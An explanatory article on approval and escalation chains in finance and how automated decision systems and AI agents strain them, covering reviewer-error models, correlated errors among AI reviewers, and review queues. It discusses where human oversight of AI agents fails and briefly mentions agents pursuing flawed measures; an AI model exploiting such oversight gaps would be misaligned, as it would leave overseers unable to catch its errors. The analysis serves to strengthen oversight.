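# Approval and escalation chains built on human judgement, and how automated decision systems strain them

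## What approval and escalation chains assume about human judgement

An approval chain is a fixed order of people who must each agree before a decision takes effect. Companies, banks and public agencies use these chains for payments, loans, contracts, insurance claims and software changes. One person proposes, another reviews, and a third may have to approve. Escalation means sending a case to someone with more authority or knowledge because it exceeds a limit or is too unclear for the people handling it. Approval and escalation chains are older than computers, and they developed among proposers and reviewers who worked at roughly the same speed.

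An automated decision system is any software that makes, recommends or carries out decisions, whether it follows fixed rules or a model that has learned from data. It can produce proposals faster than anyone can read them, or act before anyone has looked. How much control remains depends on what the approval chain assumed about human judgement. An ordinary payment shows most of these assumptions.

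### One supplier payment, from proposal to audit

JoVE's teaching material *Control Features of a Bank Account* describes a fictional manufacturer called Prim Corporation. Department heads at Prim may authorise spending of up to $5,000. The chief financial officer (CFO) must approve anything larger, and a payment above $10,000 needs two signatures, usually those of the CFO and the operations manager. Suppose Prim also has an accounts clerk who may settle bills of up to $500 alone, and she receives a $12,000 invoice for machine parts.

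A clerk compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, then enters the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account into the payment system. In Citi's terms for its business customers, she is the maker, and the person who checks and approves her entry is the checker. The maker-checker rule, or four-eyes principle, forbids anyone to approve a transaction they entered. Citi bases the rule on human error, since even clever, well-trained people eventually make mistakes and a second person may spot them. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle*, an entry in a risk management wiki, adds that the rule is also meant to prevent insider fraud, and requires the second person to be independent and competent. Deterring fraud and catching errors require different things of the checker. A checker who only skims may still deter a dishonest clerk, who cannot know how closely anyone will look,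 but skimming does nothing about a mistyped account number.

The $12,000 invoice is far above the clerk's authority limit, which is the largest decision, usually in money or risk, that a person may make without asking someone more senior. Public bodies use such limits too. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) rulebook for federal agencies, allows only people acting within the scope of their authority to authorise and execute transactions. GAO regards this as the main assurance that only valid transactions go through, and it lets managers require approval from several levels where the risk is greater. Citi lets customers on one of its payment platforms set up as many as nine approval levels for high-value or sensitive payments.

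The invoice goes past the department head to the CFO and the operations manager because of its amount alone, a test that a computer can apply perfectly well. Escalation is less dependable when it relies on someone's doubt. If the supplier's bank details had changed the week before, the clerk should escalate even a $300 bill, but she will do so only if she notices the change and finds it odd.

Once both managers have signed and the money has left, other people take over. The Bank for International Settlements' core principles for banking supervision list three functions that a bank must keep separate: committing the bank, paying away its funds, and accounting for its assets and liabilities. Prim is not a bank, but on the same principle, someone other than the clerk and the two signatories would reconcile the payment with the books. Prim's finance team also receives alerts about transfers above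 $50,000 and all international transfers. The alerts are a detective control, which finds problems after the event, while the signatures are a preventive control. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, and notes that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how quickly problems are corrected.

Months later, an internal auditor may select the $12,000 payment for review. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), guidelines from the international body of bank supervisors, keeps auditors from designing or operating the controls they examine and gives them full access to records. It also recommends rotating auditors between tasks, because continuous routine work may impair their critical judgement. The same risk presumably applies to a manager who approves invoices all day.

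The board of directors never sees this invoice. A bank's board instead oversees the bank's risk appetite, which BIS defines as the level and types of risk that the bank is willing to assume, "decided in advance". Limits such as the clerk's $500 are in effect small parts of that decision. The Basel Committee also holds the board ultimately responsible for ensuring that management maintains adequate controls, and expects the board to review those controls at least once a year. Boards and managers also have legal duties.

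### Why the proposer does not approve

The standard economic account of this division comes from Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They split a decision into four steps:

- initiation, the drawing up of proposals for using resources and structuring contracts;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
- implementation, the execution of ratified decisions;
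- monitoring, the measurement of how well the decision makers performed, together with the rewards that follow.

The same people usually initiate and implement a decision, and Fama and Jensen group these two steps as decision management. They group ratification and monitoring as decision control. At Prim the clerk initiates, the two managers ratify, the accounts department implements, and the auditor and the board monitor.

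Fama and Jensen argue for keeping management and control apart because the people who run a large organisation mostly spend other people's money. Whatever remains after a company has paid its fixed obligations belongs to its shareholders, so a manager who steers an order to a friend's overpriced firm bears little of the loss. Without effective control, Fama and Jensen argue, such managers are more likely to act against the owners' interests. Their remedy is to give no individual exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. This separation is unnecessary when the decision maker is also the owner. The proprietor of a small workshop can order parts, approve the order and pay for it, because she is spending her own money and has most of the relevant knowledge.

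Knowledge matters in large organisations too, and much of it is costly to pass on. For example, the clerk knows which supplier delivers late, and the operations manager knows which machine is about to fail. It is therefore efficient for people lower down, who have the facts, to make proposals and for people above them to ratify those proposals. Fama and Jensen also count on colleagues, who learn a good deal about each other's work by doing it together and informally pass what they know to the hierarchy.

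As evidence, they compare large corporations, professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits, and argue that similar hierarchies and boards recur across them. This comparison supports a claim about which structures survive competition, but it does not measure how often a CFO catches a bad invoice. The argument is also about motive. It explains why the approver should not share the proposer's interests, but does not address how many proposals an approver can read in a day.

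### Six assumptions

One can infer at least six assumptions about judgement from what the rulebooks require people to do, though the rulebooks do not list them.

1. Decisions are separate events. An authority limit caps the size of one decision, and it caps the total loss only if decisions do not repeat or add up. The assumption fails when software copies one wrong bank account into 400 payments of $450, each below the clerk's limit and together worth $180,000. EY, the consultancy, sees the danger of AI agents here, in a chain of repeated errors that grows before anyone notices.

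2. Decisions arrive no faster than people can read them. A manager who receives 300 approval requests in an hour has twelve seconds for each, which is not enough to open the invoice. Badal Bhushan, a security engineer writing in the *Financial Express*, claims that an AI agent may trigger more workflows in a day than many employees would in months. He offers no measurements, though a far smaller gap would be enough to swamp a reviewer.

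3. Proposer and reviewer err independently. If they do, the chance that both miss an error is the product of their separate chances, and shared blind spots eat into that gain. Suppose the CFO checks the account number against the same supplier file from which the clerk copied it, and a fraudster has already altered the file. Standards do more to secure independence of interests than independence of error. BIS, for instance, wants banks to set the pay of control staff independently of the business lines they oversee, and GAO concedes that separating duties cannot absolutely prevent fraud when employees collude. But two honest people on separate payrolls can still make the same mistake.

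4. The reviewer can reconstruct the reasons. The clerk's proposal comes with an invoice, an order and a delivery note, and a sceptical manager can go through them. That is no longer possible when the approval screen shows "pay, 94% confidence" and nothing about the documents behind the figure. The manager can still agree or refuse, but neither answer amounts to a check.

5. There is time to stop the action between approval and harm. Call the period in which someone can still undo an action without growing cost its reversibility window. With an instant transfer, a thief may have moved the money on before the finance team opens the alert. A commentary from the World Economic Forum (2026) warns that with AI agents the delay between a directive and a catastrophic execution "shrinks to zero". That is too sweeping as a general statement, since a company can cancel an unshipped order for days and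 cannot recall a leaked customer list at all.

6. A named person made the decision. The signature tells the auditor whom to ask, and it gives monitoring, in Fama and Jensen's sense, somebody to reward or dismiss. It loses that use when the inquiry into a bad payment ends at a threshold that a long-disbanded project team chose three years earlier. Gulzar Singh, a banking consultant, argues in Retail Banker International's *When financial judgement becomes infrastructure* that this is already normal in banks. Staff settle most outcomes when they define thresholds and encode rules, well before anyone clicks "approve", and when somebody later challenges a decision, nobody can say who exercised judgement. He names no cases, so this is testimony from a practitioner and not a finding.

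Singh's point also implies that several of these assumptions were shaky before anyone deployed an AI agent. Employees have long split large invoices into small ones to stay under a limit, and credit thresholds replaced discretionary review years ago. The assumptions also support each other. A long reversibility window makes hurried reading much less dangerous, because an auditor or a puzzled supplier can still report a problem while the money is recoverable. Good documentation helps only a reviewer who has time to read it. The failure of any one assumption therefore seems unlikely to ruin a chain, and serious problems are more likely when two or three fail together.

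### Three degrees of automation

How much automation strains the chain depends on how much of the decision a company hands over. In the mildest case, software only makes recommendations. A program compares the $12,000 invoice with the order and suggests paying, holding or querying it, and nothing happens until a person acts. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a five-level scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars, places this at the advisory level. People often call this having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. The chain keeps all its signatures, but the third and fourth assumptions are strained because a manager who relies on the recommendation inherits its errors and may not be able to see the reasons for it.

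Some software goes further and makes decisions itself, within limits. Prim might let a program pay every invoice under $5,000 that matches an order and send the rest to a manager. The program then has its own authority limit, and people see only the exceptions. The trade journal Electronic Payments International describes this shift in card and transfer systems. These systems used to check format, balance, routing and timing before carrying out an instruction, and left judgement to underwriters and human reviewers. Now rules engines determine whether a transaction is "safe". Whoever chose Prim's $5,000 threshold made thousands of later decisions at once, probably without thinking of it that way, which strains the first and sixth assumptions.

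An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a database or e-mail. An agent told to keep machine parts in stock at the lowest cost might compare suppliers, write to three of them, place an order, create a supplier record and schedule the payment. It is no longer obvious which of these steps is "the decision", so the company has to choose where in the sequence a person should review the agent's work. Each step may look harmless to a reviewer who sees it alone. The World Economic Forum commentary, which also uses a procurement agent as its example, says that such systems usually fail by competently pursuing a flawed measure, not by breaking down. If that is right, a reviewer looking for malfunctions will miss the usual kind of failure.

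*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. The essay grades autonomy by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To choose among these levels, Zeltser suggests requiring a person's approval for high-stakes, irreversible actions and leaving low-stakes, reversible ones to the machine. This reserves scarce human attention for the actions with the shortest reversibility window.

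Fama and Jensen's reasoning applies awkwardly to all this software. A program bears none of the financial consequences of its proposals, so their case for separate ratification looks stronger than it does for a clerk. But their account also relies heavily on rewards, and because a program has no salary, reputation or career, those rewards can reach only the people who built, bought or configured it.

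### What each kind of evidence can establish

Much of the writing on these strains is argument by consultants and practitioners, which helps identify where a chain might fail but not whether it does. Theory can show what must follow if, for instance, requests arrive faster than reviewers clear them, but finding out whether they do requires measurement. In an experiment, the researcher plants the errors and knows the right answers, and can therefore isolate a cause, though a volunteer in a laboratory has less at stake than a CFO. Company records cover real work at full volume. They can show that an approval came after nine seconds, but usually not whether the reviewer had read the request or whether the decision was right. Researchers have to use surveys and interviews to learn about workload, pressure and private doubts, and the answers depend on people's memory and candour. Case reports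 prove that a failure can happen and often trace it step by step, but because investigators write them about failures, they don't show how often similar chains worked.

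## How successive reviewers filter errors in theory

The standard model of what a second reviewer adds comes from the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), they argued that the arrangement of decision makers affects which of their mistakes get through. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they extended the analysis to any number of reviewers and included the cost of each review.

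In their model, proposals are either good or bad, and each reviewer approves good ones more often than bad ones but is never certain. Everyone wants the same outcome, so the model excludes fraud, and a reviewer tells the next person only yes or no. In a hierarchy, each approval sends the proposal up to the next reviewer, and it takes effect only if all of them approve it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a refusal sends the proposal to someone else. Prim's payment chain is a hierarchy. A bank whose branches decide separately is closer to a polyarchy, since an applicant refused at one branch can try another.

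### The arithmetic of independent reviewers

Let p be the probability that one reviewer approves a given kind of proposal. In a hierarchy, each reviewer passes a share p of the proposals they receive, so a share pⁿ remains after n reviewers. In a polyarchy, a proposal fails only if all n reviewers reject it, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the share that passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Both formulas assume that reviewers err independently, so the first reviewer's mistake about a bad proposal doesn't make the second reviewer more likely to make one.

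A hypothetical reviewer passes 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. Of the 1,000 proposals that arrive, 900 are good and earn $1,000 each, and 100 are bad and lose $10,000 each.

| Arrangement | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | $610,000 |
| Two in sequence | 81% | 4% | $689,000 |
| Three in sequence | 72.9% | 0.8% | $648,100 |
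| Either of two | 99% | 36% | $531,000 |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | $770,800 |

The second reviewer stops 16 more bad proposals, which saves $160,000, and wrongly refuses 81 good ones, which costs $81,000. A third stops only about three more bad proposals and refuses another 73 good ones, so adding her loses the company money. Each further reviewer has fewer bad proposals left to catch but still refuses a tenth of the good ones that reach her.

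Whether a hierarchy or a polyarchy is better depends on how much harm bad proposals could do compared with what good ones could earn. If a bad proposal in the example cost $5,000 instead of $10,000, one reviewer, two in sequence and either of two would all produce results within $2,000 of each other. The either-of-two rule does better for smaller losses, and the sequence does better for larger ones. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a hierarchy should have more levels when the mix of proposals is worse, and fewer when the mix is better or reading is expensive.

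By their formula, however, making each bad proposal ten times as harmful raises the best number of levels by only about one and a half for reviewers like these, ignoring reading costs. If each bad proposal loses $100,000, three reviewers in sequence are best, narrowly ahead of four. Nine such reviewers in sequence, the most that Citi's platform allows, would refuse 61% of the good proposals.

A hierarchy spends less on reading than a committee in which everyone reads everything, because the second reviewer never reads the proposals that the first rejects. In the example, two reviewers in sequence do 1,830 readings, compared with 2,000 for a committee of two. The second reviewer is worth adding as long as a reading costs less than about $95. Sah and Stiglitz add that reviewing in sequence takes longer.

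The two-of-three rule does best in the table, and it needs a third reading only when the first two reviewers disagree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which one of the first two reviewers is a machine. Companies that still require every signature may do so to prevent fraud, since two colluding reviewers can outvote the third under the two-of-three rule.

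### Copied verdicts and shared blind spots

The second reviewer might instead copy the first reviewer's decision half the time and judge for herself the other half. The first reviewer approves 20 of the 100 bad proposals. The second approves ten of those by copying and two of the ten she judges herself. Twelve bad proposals get through, three times the four that independent reviewers would let pass.

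Copying also lets through some good proposals that the second reviewer would have refused, so 85.5% of good proposals pass and the net gain is $649,500. That is $39,500 more than one reviewer achieves, or half of what an independent second reviewer would add, and the company still pays for all the copying reviewer's readings.

In an approval chain, the second reviewer can easily copy the first. The second reviewer knows that the first approved every proposal that arrives, even if the company hides the first reviewer's name and comments. To make the second review blind, the company would have to send proposals to both reviewers at once or mix some rejected proposals into the second reviewer's queue.

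The same 12% can arise without any copying. Suppose 100 out of 900 bad proposals rely on the fraudster's altered supplier file. Each reviewer approves all 100 and one in ten of the other 800, which makes 180 out of 900, or 20% as before. The second reviewer, working honestly and alone, approves the same 100 and eight of the remaining 80, which makes 108 out of 900, or 12%.

The two pairs need different remedies. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer brings the copying pair back to 4% but doesn't help the pair with the altered file. Adding a third reviewer who copies half the time lowers the copying pair's figure to 7.2%, while adding one who consults the same altered file leaves the other pair's figure at 11.2%. Only a reviewer who uses another source, such as a phone call to the supplier, can catch those 100 proposals.

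If reviewers share a blind spot for bad proposals but still approve good ones independently, a second review can add nothing. In the earlier example, the pair with the altered file nets $609,000, slightly less than one reviewer alone. Requiring a third approval makes an approved proposal slightly less likely to be good. Good proposals are 6.75 times as likely as bad ones to get two approvals, but only about 6.5 times as likely to get three, because the third reviewer rejects more good proposals and catches almost no more bad ones.

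A company may not be able to tell from its approval log whether its reviewers share the same errors or copy one another's verdicts. In *Recursive Organization Improvement*, Wang (2026) simulated reviews by people and AI agents with both kinds of dependence, and identified a two-actor case in which both produce identical public records but respond differently to blinding. A timestamp shows when somebody published a verdict, but to find out whether the next reviewer had read it, the company needs a record of what each reviewer saw. The results come from a simulated organisation, but the point about records is logical and doesn't depend on the simulation's settings.

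Real reviewers probably do some of both. Berger and colleagues note that people who decide separately still tend to use similar information and process it similarly, and they cite research in which human decisions correlated more with those of other humans than with those of machines. This supports pairing a person with a machine rather than with a second person who has the same training, but it doesn't support pairing two machines.

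### What committees of AI agents add

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how often language models make errors on the same cases. They asked 28 models to approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Half of the mathematical solutions contained a planted arithmetic error, and 157 of the 357 programs contained a change that made them fail an official test. Each model voted on every item four times, giving 174,384 votes.

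Li and Hai express the overlap as a latent correlation. They model each verdict as the result of a hidden score that is partly shared by all the agents and partly specific to each one. When the correlation is 0, the agents err independently, and when it is 1, they effectively share a single judgement.

Repeated runs of one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking a majority of three runs reduced the average loss by only 0.001. A company that records three approvals from the same model in effect has one approval. Openly downloadable models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. With those values, Li and Hai's formula shows that two of the reviewers in the earlier example, working in sequence, would pass about 84% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, compared with 81% and 4% if they were independent.

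The models in this protocol did not see each other's votes, so copying cannot explain why their errors overlap, and blinding would not reduce the overlap. Buying the second model from another supplier may not help much either. After adjusting for capability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear tendency for models of the same family to err together on bad items more than other pairs did. It is safer to test candidate models on cases with known answers and choose a pair that makes different mistakes.

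Adding more agents runs into a limit. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N agents as p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, where p is each agent's accuracy and ρ the average correlation between the agents' correctness. If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards nothing as N grows. Otherwise it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. The two reviewers with the altered supplier file have a correlation of 0.5 on bad proposals, and at that level a hundred agents give a vote about as noisy as that of two independent ones. (This ρ measures the verdicts themselves and is usually smaller than Li and Hai's latent correlation for the same pair.)

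Li and Hai derive a similar limit for error rates. In their model, a majority vote of infinitely many agents, each right 80% of the time, would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors as one agent, depending on where the correlation falls in the range measured in data.

Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of the items, used them to choose an approval threshold for committees of three to nine agents, and tested the choice on the other half. Their measure of loss depends on the ratio of potential harm from bad proposals to potential gain from good ones, as in the money example, and they varied this ratio from a quarter to four. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. A threshold that took account of potential harm and gain but assumed independence reduced this to 52.50, and one that also took account of the correlations reduced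 it to 50.77.

About four-fifths of the improvement came from setting the threshold by the cost of each kind of mistake, which Sah and Stiglitz had recommended in 1988. Accounting for correlation added a small further gain, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 2.33, though it changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, not always in the same direction. Costlier false approvals call for more required approvals, but when agents share more errors on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it looks, as with the altered supplier file. Requiring more AI reviewers to agree because their errors are correlated would therefore be wrong in some cases.

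The votes are real, but Li and Hai limit their estimates to these models and benchmarks. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but a company may not know for years whether a supplier contract was a good idea, so the exact correlations are unlikely to carry over to invoices or loans. It seems safer to assume that several runs of one model make nearly the same mistakes, at least until the company has tested its own system.

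### When extra reviewers take less care

The analysis so far treats a reviewer's error rate as fixed. Sah and Stiglitz partly defend this assumption. They show that when reviewers pass more than half of good proposals and fewer than half of bad ones, and all want what the organisation wants, none of them can improve the outcome by second-guessing colleagues. But their model leaves out the wish to save effort, which gives a manager a reason to skim an invoice when she knows that the CFO will read it after her.

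The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known version of this objection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article about the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. He warned that more guards could produce less security. Approval chains are closely comparable, because a bad payment, like an intruder, gets through only if everyone misses it. Sagan described three mechanisms. The first is shirking, in which each person relies on the others. The second is common-mode error, in which a single fault, such as a guard who works for the attackers, defeats all the safeguards together. The third is overcompensation, which in an approval chain would mean that people submit riskier proposals because they trust the next reviewer to catch the bad ones.

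Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and assumed that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards at 60% each then stop 84% of intrusions, three at 45% stop slightly fewer, and six stop none. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that this result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount for each guard. If each extra guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the combined figure rises to about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

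Bunn found no public data that would show which curve is right. He pointed out that extra people can make each guard more effective, since a larger force can keep two people on every critical task. But he also listed practical causes of decline other than shirking, such as longer shifts for existing staff and hurried hiring.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modelled a team in which each member chooses how carefully to check, bears the cost of that care alone, and suffers the same penalty as everyone else if an error gets through. Adding a member makes all the others less careful, but the team still misses fewer errors if the elasticity of the marginal cost of monitoring, with respect to a member's own chance of missing an error, is greater than one.

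The effect of adding a reviewer depends on how much effort it takes a reviewer to halve her chance of missing an error, and then to halve it again. If every halving takes the same effort, the others slacken by just enough to cancel the new reviewer's work, and twenty reviewers miss as many errors as two. If each halving takes more effort than the one before, adding a reviewer helps. Proofreading is probably like this, because the first look catches the obvious mistakes and the last few take hours to find. If each halving takes less effort than the one before, for example because most of the work is opening the file and understanding the case, adding a reviewer lets more errors through.

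Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in a guard force. Common-mode error made security fall as the force grew, while shirking wasted effort and made the fall worse. According to an earlier version of the paper, overcompensation alone did not make security fall as the force grew, but Ghaffarzadegan found that it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. In the simulation, infiltration grew with the number of guards, so the result applies best to companies where any one of many people can approve a payment, since each additional login is another one to steal. It applies less where every reviewer must agree.

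In the money example, two independent reviewers can become less careful and do better than one careful reviewer until each passes about 34% of bad proposals instead of 20%, assuming that they treat good proposals as before. Above that rate, the company would be better off with one reviewer who knows that nobody else will look.

Laboratory experiments suggest that whether a second reviewer helps can depend on whether reviewers expect to be judged individually. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants checked an automated system alone or in pairs. Those who worked in pairs and expected only the team's performance to count each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined result was no better than one person's. Applied loosely to the example, each reviewer would stop 60% of bad proposals instead of 80%, and the pair would net $569,000, compared with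 $610,000 for one careful reviewer. When paired participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested people who worked one after the other, as reviewers in an approval chain do. Participants searched images for rare targets, a task modelled on reading mammograms. When the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, neither reduced their effort. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time searching, though they found as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs found more targets than people working alone in both experiments, so a second inspection helped even when the second inspector had seen the first one's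 marks.

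## What theory predicts when decisions outpace reviewers

A reviewer's working day limits how many proposals an approval chain can handle, however accurate she is. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, built a theory of escalation on the scarcity of expert time. In his model, production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and specialists handle the exceptional or harder ones. This division makes sense when it is hard to tell in advance who can solve a given problem. The worker tries first, and a specialist spends time on the problem only if the worker fails.

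### How many decisions one expert can support

How many workers one expert can support depends on how often they ask for help and how long each request takes. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, write the limit as h × n × (1 − z) = 1, where z is the share of problems a worker solves alone, h is the fraction of the expert's time each request takes, and n is the number of workers whose requests fill the expert's time. A request takes the same time whether or not the expert knows the answer.

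Suppose a payment company's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and escalates 1% of them to a human reviewer. If each review takes six minutes, those 100 cases take ten hours. A reviewer who works eight hours can clear only 80 cases, the number that 8,000 decisions would produce. If the volume rises to 100,000 decisions a day, she can keep up only if the software escalates no more than 0.08% of them.

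Better software that halved the share of exceptions would double the number of decisions one reviewer can support, if each review still took six minutes. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because the software is likely to settle the easier exceptions, and those that still reach the reviewer may take eight or ten minutes each.

A worker in this model also knows when she has failed, but software can pay a fraudulent invoice with 94% confidence and not escalate it. The ten hours therefore cover only the cases the software flagged as doubtful. Finding the missed errors takes further review, such as checking a sample of the payments that went through.

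Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to the model. Firms can turn computing power into as many agents as they can pay for, all with the same knowledge, and each agent can either do routine work or advise others. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, partly because, by an estimate they cite, current models work 10 to 100 times faster than people. There are then more agents than people can support, so some agents have to work without an expert's help. In one of their numerical examples, answering a request for help takes an expert half as long as a worker spends on the whole job. At that rate, one expert can support about three and a half agents that solve 42.5% of their problems alone, or about thirteen that solve 85%.

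The consequences for people depend on the agents' level of knowledge. If it is about the same as that of the people who previously did the routine work, the best experts move to supporting agents, and the remaining human workers take their questions to less knowledgeable colleagues. If it matches that of the former experts, the least knowledgeable workers ask the agents for help. A firm does not place one AI agent above another in either case, because the second would add no knowledge. Li and Hai's finding that repeated runs of one model make nearly identical errors is consistent with this reasoning.

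Total output in the model is higher when agents may work alone than when they may only advise. This result depends on failure doing little harm. In the model, an agent that cannot solve a problem produces nothing and wastes some computing time, whereas an agent that pays the wrong supplier loses the company's money. If the model included such losses, leaving some agents idle could be better than letting them work alone.

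*The Turing Valley* (2024) extends the analysis to problems that need two kinds of knowledge, where a person and a machine can each have knowledge the other lacks. Together they may solve a problem that neither could solve alone, which gives a firm a stronger reason to put a person above an agent. But human time still limits how many such pairings can exist.

These models don't account for when requests arrive. A firm in Ide and Talamàs's model hires exactly enough workers to fill the expert's time, so the expert's utilisation is 100%. If requests arrive at irregular intervals, that is already too many workers for the expert to keep up with.

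### Why requests wait even when the reviewer has time to spare

If a reviewer takes five minutes per request on average and 10 requests arrive each hour, she is free for a sixth of her time, yet the average request waits 25 minutes before she opens it. Her free minutes come when the queue is empty, and she cannot save them for the next rush.

The standard formula for this wait dates from the 1930s, and Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply it to work done with AI. With u for utilisation, m for the average time a review takes and c² for how much review times vary, the average wait is

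W = u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × m.

The variability term c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. It is 0 if every review takes the same time, and 1 in the common textbook case where most reviews are short and a few are long.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait if c² = 1 | Average wait if every review takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
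| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 27.5 minutes |
| 12 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The average wait is 5 minutes at six requests an hour, but an increase from ten requests an hour to eleven adds 30 minutes to the average.

These figures assume that one reviewer takes requests in order of arrival and that the requests arrive at random, independently of each other. They are also long-run averages, so the average wait would be shorter than 55 minutes if the reviewer started every morning with an empty queue. Software may well submit requests in bursts instead of at random, which makes waits longer. If a program submits 50 requests at once at nine o'clock, they wait about two hours on average, and the last one waits about four. Bartolucci and Vivo give an approximation for such cases,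 which replaces the 1 in (1 + c²) with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are.

### How faster drafts can lengthen the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two ways of handling the same tasks. In the manual route, a person does the whole task. In the AI route, software drafts the result with almost no human time and a person checks it, but some errors escape the check and the same team has to repair them later. The human time per task is then the review time, plus the repair time if an error escaped.

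In their illustration, manual work takes an hour on average. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, and 15% of drafts need repairs, which must average about two hours and twenty minutes to match their totals. The AI route therefore averages 51 minutes per task, but its times vary far more, with a c² of 1.25 compared with 0.10 for manual work. Long jobs lengthen a queue disproportionately because more requests arrive during a long job than during a short one, and all of them have to wait for it to end.

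With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual route and 42 for the AI route. The two waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. Above that rate, the manual team is so close to its limit that the nine minutes AI saves per task matter more than the variation it adds. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the average wait is almost five hours for the manual route and a little over three for the AI route.

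The penalty in this example is modest, however. The waits are counted only until someone starts the task, and the AI route then finishes it nine minutes sooner on average. Counting both waiting and handling, the AI route is at most about a minute slower at any arrival rate. The longer wait matters most where a delay before anyone looks is itself dangerous. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers for illustration, and they expect companies to find the variation hard to measure because it depends on rare, expensive failures. They also note that outsourcing or delegating to junior staff could produce the same pattern.

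A team that takes an hour to do each task by hand is overloaded if 1.1 tasks arrive each hour, and its backlog grows without limit. In the same example, the company would have to send at least 61% of tasks through the AI route to bring the load below the team's capacity. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, even sending all of them would not be enough. However fast the AI drafts, it relieves an overloaded team only if review and repair together take less human time than doing the work by hand. A company can easily misjudge this if customers or another department deal with the escaped errors, because the team's records don't include their time.

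### Why a busy reviewer rationally checks less

So far the reviewer has spent the same time on every draft, but Bartolucci and Vivo also let her vary it according to warning signs such as a missing calculation or an unusual request. Checking a draft for longer lowers the chance that an error escapes, with diminishing returns, but delays everything else in the queue. She weighs these two effects and skips any draft whose risk of error is below θ/(κK), where θ is the loss from the delay caused by an hour of review, κ measures how quickly review finds errors, and K is the loss from an escaped error.

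Suppose that an escaped error costs $1,000 and that an hour of review catches 86% of errors, which corresponds to a κ of 2. When the queue is short and an hour of review causes $100 of delay, the reviewer skips drafts with less than a 5% risk of error. When congestion raises the cost of delay to $400, she skips drafts with less than a 20% risk. She spends 54 minutes on a draft with a 30% risk when the queue is short, and 12 minutes when it is congested. She stops checking each draft when its remaining risk falls to the threshold, so congestion also raises the risk left in the drafts she does examine from 5% to 20%.

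The reviewer is minimising total cost, not being careless, and a manager with the same aim would tell her to do the same. Reducing the queue would therefore remove the effect, but training her to be more conscientious would not.

The cost of delay depends on how much checking the reviewer does, so Bartolucci and Vivo solve for a level at which the two are consistent. In one calculation, they make risky drafts more common while keeping the total number of drafts constant. The threshold for checking rises from about 11% to 33%, because the riskier drafts take more of the team's time and lengthen the queue. Any given draft therefore gets less scrutiny, even though more drafts deserve it. They note that this response is plausible but not guaranteed under every set of assumptions. They also note that some versions of the problem have several solutions, and they report the least congested one.

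The rule protects large decisions better than small ones. If an escaped error costs $100,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold in the congested case is only 0.2%, so a sensible reviewer would still read nearly every large payment. But she must be able to recognise risk at a glance, which is difficult when software writes every draft in the same confident style. A fixed threshold also helps attackers, who can learn what a low-risk case looks like and imitate it. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore suggest adding some random checks.

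### When escalation comes too late

A long queue is harmless if the decision can wait. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents while they run, compares the expected wait for review with the action's reversibility window, the time in which it can still be undone. If the wait is longer than the window, escalation is ineffective even though a person eventually reads every case. A company can calculate the expected wait from its arrival rate, review times and number of reviewers, and so check whether human review would come in time.

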